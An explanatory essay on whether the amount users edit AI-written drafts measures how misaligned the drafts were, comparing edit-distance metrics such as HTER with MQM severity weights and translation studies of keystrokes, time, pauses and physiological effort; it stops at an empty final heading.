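# Does the Effort Users Spend Correcting AI Text Measure How Misaligned It Was?

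## Editing effort, error severity and the claim that one measures the other

Editing effort is the work a person does to make a machine-written text usable. Researchers on machine translation have measured it for decades, partly to learn whether correcting a machine's translation is faster than translating from scratch, and partly to gauge the translation's quality indirectly. More recently, researchers on large language models (LLMs) have counted the changes a user makes to an AI draft and treated the count as a sign of how far the draft fell short of what the user wanted.

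Suppose an assistant drafts a line of advice for each of two clinicians. The first draft reads "You should take ibuprofen while you are on this medicine." The word "not" is missing, and the clinician puts it back. The second draft correctly reads "You should not take ibuprofen while you are on this medicine," but the clinician finds it stiff and sends "Please avoid ibuprofen until you have finished this medicine." The first draft was worse for the patient, but the second would score much worse by a count of changed words.

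### The claim

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, state the claim most directly. Write y for the assistant's draft and y′ for the version the user ends up with. The edit cost is then

c = Δ_edit(y, y′)

where Δ_edit is some measure of the distance between two texts. The cost is zero only if the user leaves the draft alone. The more the user has to edit, they write, "the more deficient is the agent's response". The set-up comes from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, who add up the costs over many tasks and make a low total the assistant's goal.

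The claim has two steps. Gao and colleagues use edit distance to measure the user's effort, and Misra and colleagues use the amount of editing to measure the draft's deficiency. Either step can fail while the other holds. A user can think for a long time and type very little, and a user can work hard on a draft that had nothing wrong with it.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medicine. It assesses how well LLMs are aligned with clinicians by estimating how much editing a drafted reply to a patient would need. A judge model compares the draft with a clinician's own reply and counts the sentences the clinician would have to add and the material they would have to delete. The score is the expected saving in editing work, with additions and deletions weighted equally. A missing warning about a drug and a missing word of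 encouragement therefore each count as one sentence to add. Seegmiller and colleagues also warn that a clinician may send a poor draft without editing it, which they call irresponsibility. Counting that clinician's actual edits would give zero, the best possible score.

User edits appeal to people who train models because they cost the developer nothing and accumulate for as long as people use the product. The usual feedback comes from annotators who are paid to compare pairs of responses, and whose work must then be checked. Edits also come from the person who needs the text, so Misra and colleagues infer that the feedback will be of reasonable quality. Gao and colleagues add that most users are not practised at writing prompts, so they find it easier to fix a decent draft than to describe what they wanted. These are good reasons to collect edits, but they do not establish what the size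 of an edit means. A user with a stake in the text has a reason to fix whatever they notice, whether the fix takes one word or fifty.

### Post-editing and its three kinds of effort

Post-editing is the translators' term for correcting a machine-produced text until it is fit for use. O'Brien (2022) explains in *How to deal with errors in machine translation* that the name dates from a time when a translator sent a text to a machine translation system and edited what came back. The post-editor has to understand the source sentence and the machine's version of it, find the errors, decide how to fix them and make the changes, which is the only one of these steps that leaves a trace in the finished text.

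The number of changes a post-editor makes depends on the instructions as well as the draft. The translation industry distinguishes light from full post-editing, and the common guidelines for light post-editing tell editors to skip purely stylistic corrections. Under both kinds, editors should remove offensive or culturally unacceptable content. O'Brien considers the ability to resist "preferential" changes, meaning changes to text that was already acceptable, part of a good post-editor's skill. Users of a writing assistant normally have no such rules to follow.

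The standard account of post-editing effort comes from Hans-Peter Krings, whose *Repairing Texts* appeared in English in 2001. In a *Book review* of that edition, Jakobsen dates the German original, a postdoctoral thesis, to 1994. Krings had participants work on paper in front of a camera, and the machine translations of the time were much worse than today's. But his division of effort into technical, temporal and cognitive has lasted.

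Technical effort is the physical work of editing: typing, deleting, cutting and pasting. Software that logs keystrokes and mouse actions records it directly. Researchers without a log often compute the distance between the draft and the final text, which leaves out everything the editor typed and then deleted.

Temporal effort is the time spent reading, checking and changing the text. A clock is enough to record it, but the recorded time also includes any interruptions, such as phone calls.

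Cognitive effort is the mental work of finding and solving problems. Krings defined it by the type and extent of the mental processes involved. Nunes Vieira (2017) points out in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation* that no instrument measures those processes directly. To infer cognitive effort, some researchers ask editors to think aloud, which slows the work and may change it. Others use eye trackers to record how often and how long editors look at a passage, or ask editors to rate their effort after each sentence on a nine-point scale from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high".

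Pauses in typing are another clue to effort, but their total length doesn't show whether the editor made a few long stops or many short ones. In *Average Pause Ratio as an Indicator of Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, Lacruz, Shreve and Angelone describe a twenty-word sentence that takes 80 seconds to edit, 40 of them spent in pauses. Pauses take up half the time whether the editor stops twice for 20 seconds each or forty times for one second each. Yet long pauses tend to go with reading and problem-solving, and clusters of short ones with complicated changes. The average pause ratio therefore divides the average length of a pause by the average time per word, which gives 5.0 for the two long pauses and 0.25 for the forty short ones.

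Krings held that cognitive and technical effort together produce temporal effort. The clinician who restored "not" might spend a minute checking the patient's record to make sure the draft was wrong, and a second typing the correction. Timing the edit would capture that minute, but a keystroke log would show only four characters, including the space. An edit cost of the kind that Misra and colleagues use is, like a keystroke count, a measure of technical effort, and translation experiments have found that measures of the three kinds of effort often disagree.

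The division has since spread beyond translation. *Time Is Effort* (2025) applies it to the evaluation of grammar correction tools, with editing time as the quantity to predict.

### Edit distance and HTER

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The best-known version, Levenshtein distance, allows insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters. Changing "drink" to "drunk" takes one substitution, and O'Brien counts six operations from "He drinks" to "He is drinking". Gao et al. and Misra et al. apply the same method to tokens, the words and word fragments that an LLM processes.

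The number of edits counted depends on which operations are permitted. Translation researchers mostly use the Translation Edit Rate (TER), which *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines over whole words and punctuation marks. TER permits insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts, which move a run of words to another place. Each operation counts as one edit, however many words move and however far. If a user moves a ten-word sentence to the top of an email, TER counts one edit. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text, so the same change can count as ten deletions and ten insertions.

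TER compares a machine's output with an independently written translation, so it heavily penalizes differences in wording. In an example from Snover and colleagues, the machine wrote "the Saudis" where the reference had "Saudi Arabia", put "this week" at the start of the sentence and left out the word "American". These differences count as four edits against a 13-word reference, a rate of 31 percent, although the machine's sentence was fluent and nearly complete in meaning.

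Their remedy was the Human-targeted Translation Edit Rate, or HTER. A fluent speaker corrects the machine's output itself until it reads well and has the right meaning, and the edits are those between the output and its own corrected version:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / (number of words in the corrected version)

Snover and colleagues divided the number of edits by the average length of the independent reference translations, so an annotator could not lower the score by writing a long correction. An AI draft usually has no independent reference, so the divisor is the length of the corrected version.

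One clinician inserted "not", which made the sentence 12 words long if the full stop counts as a word, so HTER is 1/12, or about 8 percent. The other clinician reworded the sentence with five substitutions ("Please", "avoid", "until", "have" and "finished" replace other words) and two deletions. The reworded sentence has 10 words, so HTER is 7/10, or 70 percent.

There is evidence that HTER correlates with quality. Snover and colleagues took 100 Arabic sentences translated into English by two systems, and compared HTER with the average of two judges' ratings for fluency and for adequacy of meaning. The correlation was 0.63, higher than the 0.48 between the two judges. But the judges did not rate how much harm an error could do, and the annotators were coached to make as few changes as possible. Snover and colleagues warn that annotators without that aim produce much higher scores, which no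 longer reflect the least editing the text needed. Ordinary users of a writing assistant don't have that aim. They edit until they like the text, which may take many more changes than making it acceptable would.

HTER has also spread to other fields. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), a dataset of dialogues that answer hate speech and misinformation, reports an HTER of 0.508 for its English dialogues, where anything above 0.4 counts as heavy editing. The score shows that the editors changed a great deal, but not whether they were removing false statements or improving the phrasing.

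### Misalignment, severity and the MQM weights

"Alignment" often refers to the goals or values of a whole AI system, but the claim about edits concerns the misalignment of a single output. That misalignment is the gap between what a text says or does and what its user would accept if fully informed. The definition specifies a fully informed user because a clinician who overlooks a missing "not" accepts a draft they would reject if they had noticed the error.

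The severity of an error is how much harm it would do if nobody corrected it. Both factual errors and value-laden errors have a severity. Value-laden errors are faults in the assumptions, preferences or recommendations a text expresses. Examples are a job advertisement that calls the future engineer "he" throughout and a summary of a political dispute that gives only one party's reasons. The summary may take more editing to correct, because it may need a new paragraph, while the advertisement needs only a few words changed.

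Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a widely used scheme for scoring the severity of translation errors. Annotators mark each error in a text and give it a type and a severity level. In W3C's *MQM Terminology*, an error is a violation of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications", and its severity level reflects its effect on the usability of the text. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the default levels and weights.

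| Severity level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A preferential change, or a fault for which the translator is not to blame |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is |
| Major | 5 | Serious effect on use or understanding, for example through a significant change of meaning |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm |

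On this scale, the missing "not" is a critical error and scores 25, while the rewording is a neutral change and scores 0. The HTER scores were in the opposite order, with 8 percent for the missing "not" and 70 percent for the rewording.

The weights are a convention. Translators at the European Parliament multiply minor, major and critical errors by 50, 150 and 1,500, according to its *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024). A critical error there counts as much as ten major ones, compared with five under the default weights. Annotators also disagree about the severity of individual errors, and Lommel and colleagues consider scores for single sentences too unreliable to use. MQM was built for translation, and its "accuracy" means faithfulness to the source text, not truth. Even so, annotators who use it have to consider how an error would affect a reader, whereas an edit distance can be computed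 without that judgment.

### Number, severity or preference

The effort a person spends editing a draft may vary with the number of errors, their severity, or the person's own preferences. Whether effort measures misalignment depends on which of these it varies with.

The number of errors in a text is easy to confuse with their severity, because a text with many errors usually has more serious ones. In a sample scorecard from Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, annotators found 16 minor and five major errors in a machine translation of a 147-word abstract. The five major errors accounted for 25 of the 41 penalty points, even though they made up less than a quarter of the errors. If an editor fixed all 21, each error would add to the edit count according to how many words the repair changed, regardless of its severity. Across many texts, the edit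 count could still correlate with the penalty, because worse translations have more errors of both kinds. To show that effort follows severity, a study has to find that serious errors take more work to fix than minor ones.

Preferential edits change a draft to suit the user's preferences and correct no error. Ungrounded edits add or rely on information the model was never given, such as an appointment the user arranged by telephone that morning. Both increase the editing effort measured for a draft that may have been as good as the model could make it.

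In the same study, HTER scores depended on who did the editing. Minder and colleagues had specialists in language technology and a group of translators and linguists correct the output of three translation systems. The specialists, who were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers, had average HTER scores between 13.8 and 24.4 percent, depending on the system. The translators' scores ran from 7.1 to 10.6 percent. Both groups changed DeepL's output least and eTranslation's most, but the translators changed eTranslation's output less than the specialists changed DeepL's. On the 24 abstracts that both groups corrected, the specialists properly fixed 255 errors and the translators 194. The specialists also replaced correct wording with other correct wording 99 times, compared with 49 for the translators. The specialists' higher scores thus came partly from noticing more errors and partly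 from taste, which HTER does not separate.

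## What would have to be true for edits to track severity

An error adds to the edit cost only if the user notices it and decides to repair it. It then adds as many edits as the repair takes. For each error i in a draft, let dᵢ be the chance that the user notices it, rᵢ the chance that a user who has noticed it makes the repair, and sᵢ the number of edits in that repair. The expected edit cost of the draft is

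E[c] = Σ dᵢ rᵢ sᵢ + P + U

The sum is over all errors in the draft, P is the average number of preferential edits, and U is the average number of ungrounded edits. The formula is a slight simplification, because a user who rewrites a sentence may remove an error and change the style at the same time.

Suppose each error has a severity weight wᵢ. The total amount of editing tracks total severity if dᵢrᵢsᵢ = k × wᵢ, with the same k for every error, and P + U is the same for every draft. Doubling a draft's total severity would then double the repair edits, while the amount of rewording and adding would stay the same.

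It is hard for edits to stay proportional to severity, because the chance that a user corrects an error can't exceed 1. A missing "not" takes one edit to repair, so it adds at most one edit to the expected total, even if every user catches it. Under MQM's default weights, it is 25 times as severe as a minor error such as a misspelling. The misspelling could therefore add at most 1/25 of an edit. Since it also takes one edit to repair, at least 96 of every 100 users would have to leave it alone.

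The problem remains under other scoring schemes. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for scoring translation errors, keeps the weights of 1, 5 and 25. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives a critical error a weight of only 10, as part of a set of weights that produced more stable rankings than three alternative sets. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) drops the critical level because the definition of a critical error often depends on context, so the missing "not" would be a major error with a weight of 5. Even at a ratio of five to one, four in five users would have to ignore the misspelling for edits to track severity.

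### Noticing, repairing and the size of the repair

Users easily notice an error that clashes with the surrounding text or with something they already know. Its severity depends on what would happen if someone acted on the text. An error can be both severe and easy to notice, as when a draft recommends surgery on the wrong leg and the reader is the surgeon who examined the patient. But if ibuprofen is dangerous with a medicine, users could still miss the error in "You should take ibuprofen while you are on this medicine," because the sentence is fluent and plausible.

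*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of 42 professional translators, relied on the intuition that critical errors are more likely than minor ones to be found by several people. To prepare highlights for other translators, the researchers marked a passage as a major error if all three translators in an initial group had changed it, and as a minor error if two had. Yet translators who worked without highlights changed only 44 percent of the critical errors the researchers had planted.

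Theories of effort also have trouble with fluent errors. Sangal (2022), in *Evaluating MT Systems*, separates the effort of understanding a machine translation from the effort of planning and typing changes. His formulas reward a translation for the information it carries over and penalize it for reading badly, but he leaves wrong information to future work. He suggests treating wrong information as part of poor fluency, measured by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity may miss an error such as a dropped "not", because the sentence can still be probable without it.

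The chance of repair is more likely to rise with severity. Someone who sees that a draft could harm a patient has a strong reason to fix it, but may let a clumsy phrase go. Some users, though, make only small edits, whatever is wrong. Misra and colleagues simulate such a "weak user", who has several preferences but edits each draft to satisfy only a sample of them. The sampling doesn't favour the preferences that matter most. If real users also avoid long repairs, r falls as s rises, and a missing section may add less to the edit cost than its length suggests.

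The size of a repair depends mostly on how many words the fault occupies. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" takes one substitution, and so does changing "big" to "large". Some severe errors need long repairs, as when the user has to delete an invented paragraph. But deleting an 80-word paragraph takes 80 edits whether it contains a harmless anecdote or a false diagnosis.

### Edits that repair nothing

Rewording would not distort the measure if every draft attracted the same amount of it. *Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018) gives an idea of how much rewording there is. Nine professional translators corrected the output of nine systems on 603 sentences from TED talks, so each sentence had nine corrected versions. For about a third of the sentences, a correction of another system's output was closer to the draft than the draft's own correction was, which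 means the translator had changed more than an alternative professional version required.

When Bentivogli and colleagues compared each draft with the nearest of the nine versions, the average edit rate fell from 30.0 to 23.8 percent for Dutch into German, and from 31.3 to 23.6 percent for Romanian into Italian. By that standard, between a fifth and a quarter of the measured editing was avoidable. The true share may be smaller, since a version can also be nearest because its translator missed an error.

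The amount of rewording also varies with the editor, as Minder and colleagues found, and with the software. In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, translators editing the same Italian drafts changed 5 percent of the text when they saw no highlights and 12 to 16 percent when the software highlighted possible errors. Translators editing the same Dutch drafts changed less with highlights than without. Each condition had only three translators per language.

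Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the user and found that it always made changes when asked to edit a response directly, even if the response already satisfied the preference they had given it. They added a first step in which GPT-4 decides whether the response needs editing.

Ungrounded edits vary for reasons that may be unrelated to the quality of the writing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 45 percent of the clinician-edited notes they studied contain at least one ungrounded edit. A model with access to the patient's latest test results would receive fewer such edits than an equally good model without that access.

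### A worked example

Two hypothetical drafts are each 200 words long. Draft A is missing one "not" and is otherwise fine. Draft B has no errors, but its user replaces 24 acceptable words. The numbers are illustrative except for the 44 percent, which is the share of planted errors that translators changed in a study by Sarti and colleagues. It therefore stands for d × r, the combined chance of noticing an error and repairing it.

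| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | One "not" missing | None |
| Edits, if the user makes them | 1 | 24 |
| HTER, if the user makes them | 0.5% | 12% |
| Chance that the user makes them | 44% | 100% |
| Expected edits | 0.44 | 24 |
| MQM penalty | 25 | 0 |

B scores about 55 times worse than A on expected edits, and would still score 24 times worse if every user caught the missing "not". A measure based on severity gives the opposite order. *LQM* subtracts the total penalty per word from 1 and multiplies the result by 100, which gives A a score of 87.5 and B a perfect 100. Changing the weight of a critical error cannot change that order, because B has no errors.

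The comparison may be unfair, since a user who likes to swap words would do so in both drafts. If that user made 24 swaps in each, A would receive 24.44 edits on average and B would receive 24. The order would now be right, but one extra synonym swap in B would reverse it. If the number of swaps varied from draft to draft with a standard deviation of ten, it would take about 4,000 drafts of each kind before the difference in average edits was twice its standard error.

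### What the formal theory assumes

Misra and colleagues make their assumptions about users explicit. Write q(y′ | x, y) for the chance that a user in context x turns draft y into y′, and π*(y | x) for the chance that an ideal assistant would produce y in that context. Their "balance equation" is

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Misra and colleagues assume that if the ideal assistant is three times as likely to write y′ as y, users given y change it to y′ three times as often as users given y′ change it to y. They also assume that users have some chance of arriving at the best response from any draft. They prove that, under these assumptions, repeated editing brings the responses closer and closer to the ideal assistant's.

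But they define the ideal assistant through the edit cost:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(−c(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the model that wrote the drafts, c(x, y) is the expected edit cost of a response, and β controls how far the ideal assistant may depart from that model. A response that users seldom change is good by definition. If most users overlook a missing "not", the faulty draft has a low expected cost, and the ideal assistant is penalized little for producing it. The proof shows what editing leads to under these assumptions, but it can't show that edit cost measures harm.

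The theory also doesn't require the size of an edit to carry information. Misra and colleagues construct an example that satisfies their assumptions even though every edit has the same cost, whatever its size. With 100 possible responses and a minimum 10 percent chance of arriving at the best one, users would edit the best response 89 percent of the time and any other response 99 percent of the time. The cost identifies the best response but doesn't distinguish a slightly flawed response from a dangerous one.

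*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) describes a setting in which a user sees what a system offers and returns something better. The theory requires this version to recover at least some fraction α of the greatest possible gain in utility, meaning value to the user, with exceptions allowed. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the edit. Restoring the missing "not" to draft A recovers the whole gain with a single word. On this view, a system can learn from users' preference for their own version without treating the number of changed words as a measure of how bad the original was.

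### Drafts left unedited

A user who leaves a draft alone may have read it and found nothing wrong, missed an error, noticed one and let it stand, or sent the draft without reading it. Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues record all of these the same way, as y′ = y with an edit distance of zero.

Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error, and users repair 44 percent of those errors and leave every sound draft alone. Out of 1,000 drafts, they would leave 956 unedited, of which 900 are sound and 56 contain a serious error. The serious error rate among unedited drafts would then be 5.9 percent. If nobody had read the drafts, it would be 10 percent, the same as among all drafts.

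The ambiguity matters when a system learns from its users. Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, infers a user's preferences from past edits and writes the next draft to suit them. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preferences it used as the right ones for that kind of task. This was reasonable in the experiments, because the simulated user checked each draft against its preferences before deciding whether to edit. But if a person sent drafts without reading them, CIPHER would store its guesses as correct even when they were wrong.

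Leaving text unedited is also partly a personal habit. Sarti and colleagues modeled their translators' edits statistically and found that how often passages went unedited depended significantly on the translator. They call the choice "highly subjective". Their editing software recorded when a translator entered and left each passage. From a log like that, a researcher can tell that a user never opened a draft, but not whether a user who did open it noticed the error.

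### Discarded drafts and deleted text

Some drafts are so bad that it is quicker to start again. Statisticians would call the repair effort for a discarded draft censored, meaning they know only that it lies beyond some limit. Repairing the draft would have taken more work than the user was willing to do, but nobody knows how much. If the dataset contains only drafts that users edited or accepted, the worst ones are missing.

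Censoring can make a worse assistant look better. Suppose every draft from one assistant needs 20 edits. Half of a second assistant's drafts need 10 edits and half need 100, but users throw away the ones that need 100. The recorded average is 20 edits for the first assistant and 10 for the second, even though the second assistant's drafts need 55 edits on average.

In the edit-cost protocols, the user produces an edited version of every response, possibly identical to the original, so there is no outcome for a discarded draft. Gao and colleagues' point that users find editing easier than prompting is plausible when the response is reasonable, but users are most likely to ask for a new draft when it is unreasonable. If a user deletes the whole text and writes a new one in the same window, the software records a very large edit distance. If the user closes the window instead, it may record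 nothing, or even an edit distance of zero, depending on its design.

Comparing the draft with the final version also misses some of the work users do on drafts they keep. If a clinician types a 30-word warning, looks up the drug, finds the warning unnecessary and deletes it, the edit distance is zero. Users probably do most of this hidden work on passages where they were unsure what was right, and those may include the serious errors.

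### When the measure could still work

The amount of editing is more likely to track severity when errors are easy to see, users are experts who read every draft, and researchers average over many texts. Visible errors and expert readers bring d and r close to 1, so few errors go uncounted. Averaging reduces the influence of any one editor's habits.

Bentivogli and colleagues met most of these conditions. Their translators corrected each draft against the source sentence, and each translator was randomly assigned an equal number of outputs from every system. A translator who liked to reword therefore raised the edit scores of all nine systems by similar amounts, which makes P roughly constant when comparing systems. Linguists also rated the same outputs for overall quality from 0 to 100. Sentences with lower ratings generally needed more editing. For one Romanian–Italian system, the correlation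 between ratings and edits was −0.58 when edits were measured against the closest of the nine corrected versions. The exceptions included poorly rated sentences that needed few edits and highly rated sentences that needed many.

Rankings can also stay the same despite large differences between editors. In Minder and colleagues' study, both groups' HTER scores ranked the three systems in the same order. Lommel and colleagues report that a translation quality rating needs a sample of more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, to have low variability. That is about seventeen drafts of the length used in the worked example, although edit counts may need far more because they include rewording.

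A ranking by edits will match a ranking by severity if the systems make the same mix of errors and differ only in how many they make. A system with half as many errors then has half the total severity and needs half as many repairs. But suppose one system makes ten minor errors per text and another makes two minor errors and one critical error. If users repair 80 percent of the minor errors and 44 percent of the critical ones, at one edit each, the first system receives 8 edits per text and the second about 2. Their MQM penalties are 10 and 27. Averaging over more texts would make the edit counts more precise, but the system with the higher penalty would still receive fewer edits.

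## Translation experiments comparing keystrokes, time and mental effort

An edit count measures a user's effort only if people who change more of a text also spend more time and thought on it. Translation researchers have tested this by having people correct machine translations while software logged their keystrokes and time, sometimes with an eye tracker or a rating scale. The researchers checked whether the sentences that took the most typing also took the most time or thought. They usually report the result as a correlation, which is 1 if two measures rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if one rises as the other falls.

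The translation systems in these experiments are outdated by 2026 standards. Some were statistical systems from around 2010, and the newest were neural systems from 2021. Current LLMs generally write more fluently, so reading and checking, which an edit count doesn't measure, probably make up a larger share of the work of correcting their drafts.

### Edits and time

*Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) compared several measures with editing time. Five professional translators corrected the same 1,047 segments, the units (usually sentences) into which translation software divides a text. The segments came from 41 systems that had translated English into Spanish for competitions between 2008 and 2012. Each segment also had at least 15 ratings from crowd workers, who judged how well the translation conveyed the right meaning but did not edit it.

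The table gives the strength of the rank correlation between each measure and seconds per word, or how closely the measure matches the order of the segments from quickest to slowest.

| Measure | Range for the five translators | Averaged over all five |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.76 |
| HTER | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Crowd workers' ratings | 0.38 to 0.48 | 0.52 |
| TER against an independent translation | 0.20 to 0.32 | 0.30 |

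Edits and keystrokes predicted time better than quality ratings did. But HTER only roughly reproduced the order of segments by time, even though both measures came from the same translator working on the same segment. Based on the squared correlations, HTER accounts for between a third and a half of the variation in rank.

Scarton and colleagues also devised a score with a more practical meaning. They sorted the segments from least to most edited, split the list at every possible point, and divided the average time per word before the split by the average after it. A random order would score about 1. Sorting by HTER gave 0.53, so the less edited segments took about half as long per word as the more edited ones. Sorting by time gave 0.39, the best possible score.

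A translator's edits predicted other translators' effort less well than their own. When Scarton and colleagues used one translator's HTER to predict the average time of the other four, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.62. The crowd workers' ratings predicted time about as well, at 0.51 to 0.61, and for two of the five translators they predicted it better than HTER. One translator's time also predicted the others' imperfectly, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.63. A user's edits are therefore better evidence of that user's effort than of the effort someone else would need to correct the same draft.

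Bentivogli and colleagues had judged edit metrics by how well they agreed with quality ratings. Scarton and colleagues argue that time is a better standard when the purpose is to save translators work, and that it might favour different metrics. But time doesn't measure severity either. Their opening example is another missing "not", an error that reverses a warning against buying a product but would take little time to fix.

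A later experiment with a neural system found a weaker link between edits and time. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021) had professional translators correct machine translations of half of 200 news segments and translate the other half from scratch. HTER correlated at 0.70 with keystrokes, 0.54 with time and 0.49 with the number of pauses, but its correlation with average pause length was close to 0.

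The correlations with edits are weaker the more a measure reflects thinking rather than typing. Ahsan and colleagues note that Moorkens and colleagues found the same trend in 2015. They suggest this is because keystrokes and time can be recorded directly, while a pause is only indirect evidence of thought. A noisy measure of mental effort would correlate weakly with edits even if mental effort itself correlated strongly with them.

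Ahsan and colleagues based these figures on nine translators. They had excluded a tenth translator, who left 68 percent of the machine translations unedited, almost three times the next highest share. Those segments would otherwise have counted as perfect translations.

### Pauses

Pauses are the obvious sign of thought in a typing log. Lacruz and colleagues recount a 2006 study in which O'Brien expected editors to spend a larger share of their time pausing on sentences that should be hard to correct. The source text of these sentences had features that cause trouble for machine translation, such as passives, long noun phrases and faulty grammar. O'Brien counted pauses of at least a second and found no significant difference in the share of time spent pausing.

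Either the troublesome features did not make the sentences harder to correct, or the share of time spent pausing is a poor sign of difficulty. Lacruz and colleagues replaced both measures in a case study of a single translator, who had 25 years' experience but had never post-edited. The translator corrected 15 segments of a software manual that a statistical system had translated into Spanish. Lacruz and colleagues counted complete editing events, so inserting a word counts as one event however many keys it takes. They classed the eight segments with four or more events as more demanding and the five with two or fewer as less demanding. They left out the two segments with three events.

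| | Less demanding segments | More demanding segments |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 62.0 seconds | 111.5 seconds |
| Time in pauses | 36.7 seconds | 48.2 seconds |
| Share of time in pauses | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Average pause ratio | 1.34 | 0.60 |

The more demanding segments took 49.5 seconds longer, but only 11.5 seconds of that was pausing. Pauses took up a smaller share of the time on these segments, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The average pause ratio differed clearly, because heavily edited segments had many short pauses and lightly edited ones had a few long ones.

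This explains how O'Brien could have missed an effect. It does not show that heavily edited segments need more thought, because Lacruz and colleagues used the number of edits to decide which segments were demanding. A segment that needed a minute of hard thinking but only one small change would have gone into the less demanding group. They stress that results from one person and so few segments need replication.

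*Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* (Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie) used a simpler measure, the number of pauses per word. Five students on a master's course in Spanish translation each corrected 90 short segments of talks that had been machine-translated into English. A pause was any gap of at least 300 milliseconds. Raising the threshold to 400 or 500 milliseconds made little difference, since the pause counts at all three thresholds were almost perfectly correlated. A threshold of 200 milliseconds risked counting the ordinary gaps between keystrokes.

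Pauses per word correlated with HTER at 0.75. After each segment, the students also rated the machine translation from 1 ("gibberish") to 5 ("very good"). Higher ratings correlated with fewer pauses per word (−0.71) and lower HTER (−0.77). If pauses per word measure mental effort, edit distance tracked that effort well in this experiment.

There are three reasons to expect a lower figure elsewhere. Each extra change requires an editor to stop typing and move the cursor, so pauses increase with edits even when every change is easy. The rating scale covered how many errors the translation had and whether starting again would be faster, which is closer to measuring editing than mental strain. Lacruz and colleagues also told the students to edit as little as possible and ignore style, which kept out many easy changes.

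Lacruz and colleagues also object to calculating total time by adding thinking time and typing time, as if the two never overlapped. Editors think while they type, and this thinking sometimes slows their typing, sometimes stops it briefly, and sometimes has no effect on it. A log of pauses can therefore capture only some of their thinking.

### Ratings, eye movements and heart rate

Researchers can also measure mental effort by asking the editor. In *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, Koponen (2012) compared people's ratings of effort with the changes editors made. Lacruz and colleagues cite this work as evidence that HTER does not fully capture mental effort.

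In *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort* (2012), Koponen, Aziz and colleagues examined whether sentences that took a long time to edit contained more difficult edits than sentences that took a short time, and how much editors differed. According to Scarton and colleagues, Koponen's team concluded that time is the most effective way to measure the mental effort of post-editing. Editing time includes the moments when an editor is thinking and not typing, though it also includes slow typing.

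Herbig, Pal and colleagues ran the experiment with the most instruments, described in a chapter of Tra&Co Group's *Translation, interpreting, cognition* (2021). Ten professional translators corrected 30 sentences that a neural system had translated from English into German. They wore a heart belt, a sports watch and two wristbands that took skin and pulse measurements, while an eye tracker and two cameras recorded them. After each sentence, they rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale. The researchers then trained statistical models to predict these ratings from the recordings.

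The table shows how much each set of measurements reduced the squared error compared with guessing the average rating every time. These reductions are calculated from the errors that Herbig and colleagues report.

| Measurements | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Edit metrics and sentence length | 15% |
| Pauses in typing | 24% |
| Editing time | 29% |
| Heart | 51% |
| Eyes | 55% |
| Skin | 58% |
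| Combination of measurements | 65% |

Edit metrics, including HTER, came last. In 80 of 151 cases, two translators gave the same sentence the same effort rating although their HTER scores differed by more than 20 percentage points. The edits alone would have suggested that one translator had worked much harder than the other.

The advantage of the bodily measurements is probably smaller than it looks. Herbig and colleagues tested the models on new recordings, but from the same ten translators, so a model could gain accuracy by learning how those people's bodies react. When they added the identity of the translator and the sentence to every model's input, the reduction rose to 45 percent for edit metrics and 58 percent for time. For the combined measurements it barely rose, to 66 percent. Edit metrics were thus more informative about a translator's effort once the models could account for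 that translator's habits.

Some of the bodily measurements may also be indirect measurements of time. The number of times the eyes paused on a spot was almost perfectly correlated with the total duration of the jumps between spots, and several of the best heart measurements were also totals for the whole sentence. All of these increase the longer a person works. Herbig and colleagues modelled this part of their analysis on an earlier one by Nunes Vieira, which they describe as finding that eye movements, pauses, editing time and ratings were all correlated but formed distinct clusters. Instruments that agree may therefore be less independent than they seem, and their agreement does not show that they all measure difficulty.

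The Tra&Co Group chapter also describes a study by Doherty and colleagues, in which people read machine translations without editing them. Total gaze time and the number of fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, were related to translation quality. Average fixation length and pupil width, which need not increase with time, were less reliable indicators of quality.

Predictions of effort are weaker evidence than ratings given afterwards. In a 2015 experiment summarized in the same chapter, Moorkens and colleagues collected ratings of how much effort a translation was expected to need and compared them with time, edits and eye movements. Expected effort correlated only weakly or very weakly with eye movements. People may have a reasonable idea of how much of a draft needs changing and still misjudge how hard the changes will be.

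### Marking errors and correcting them

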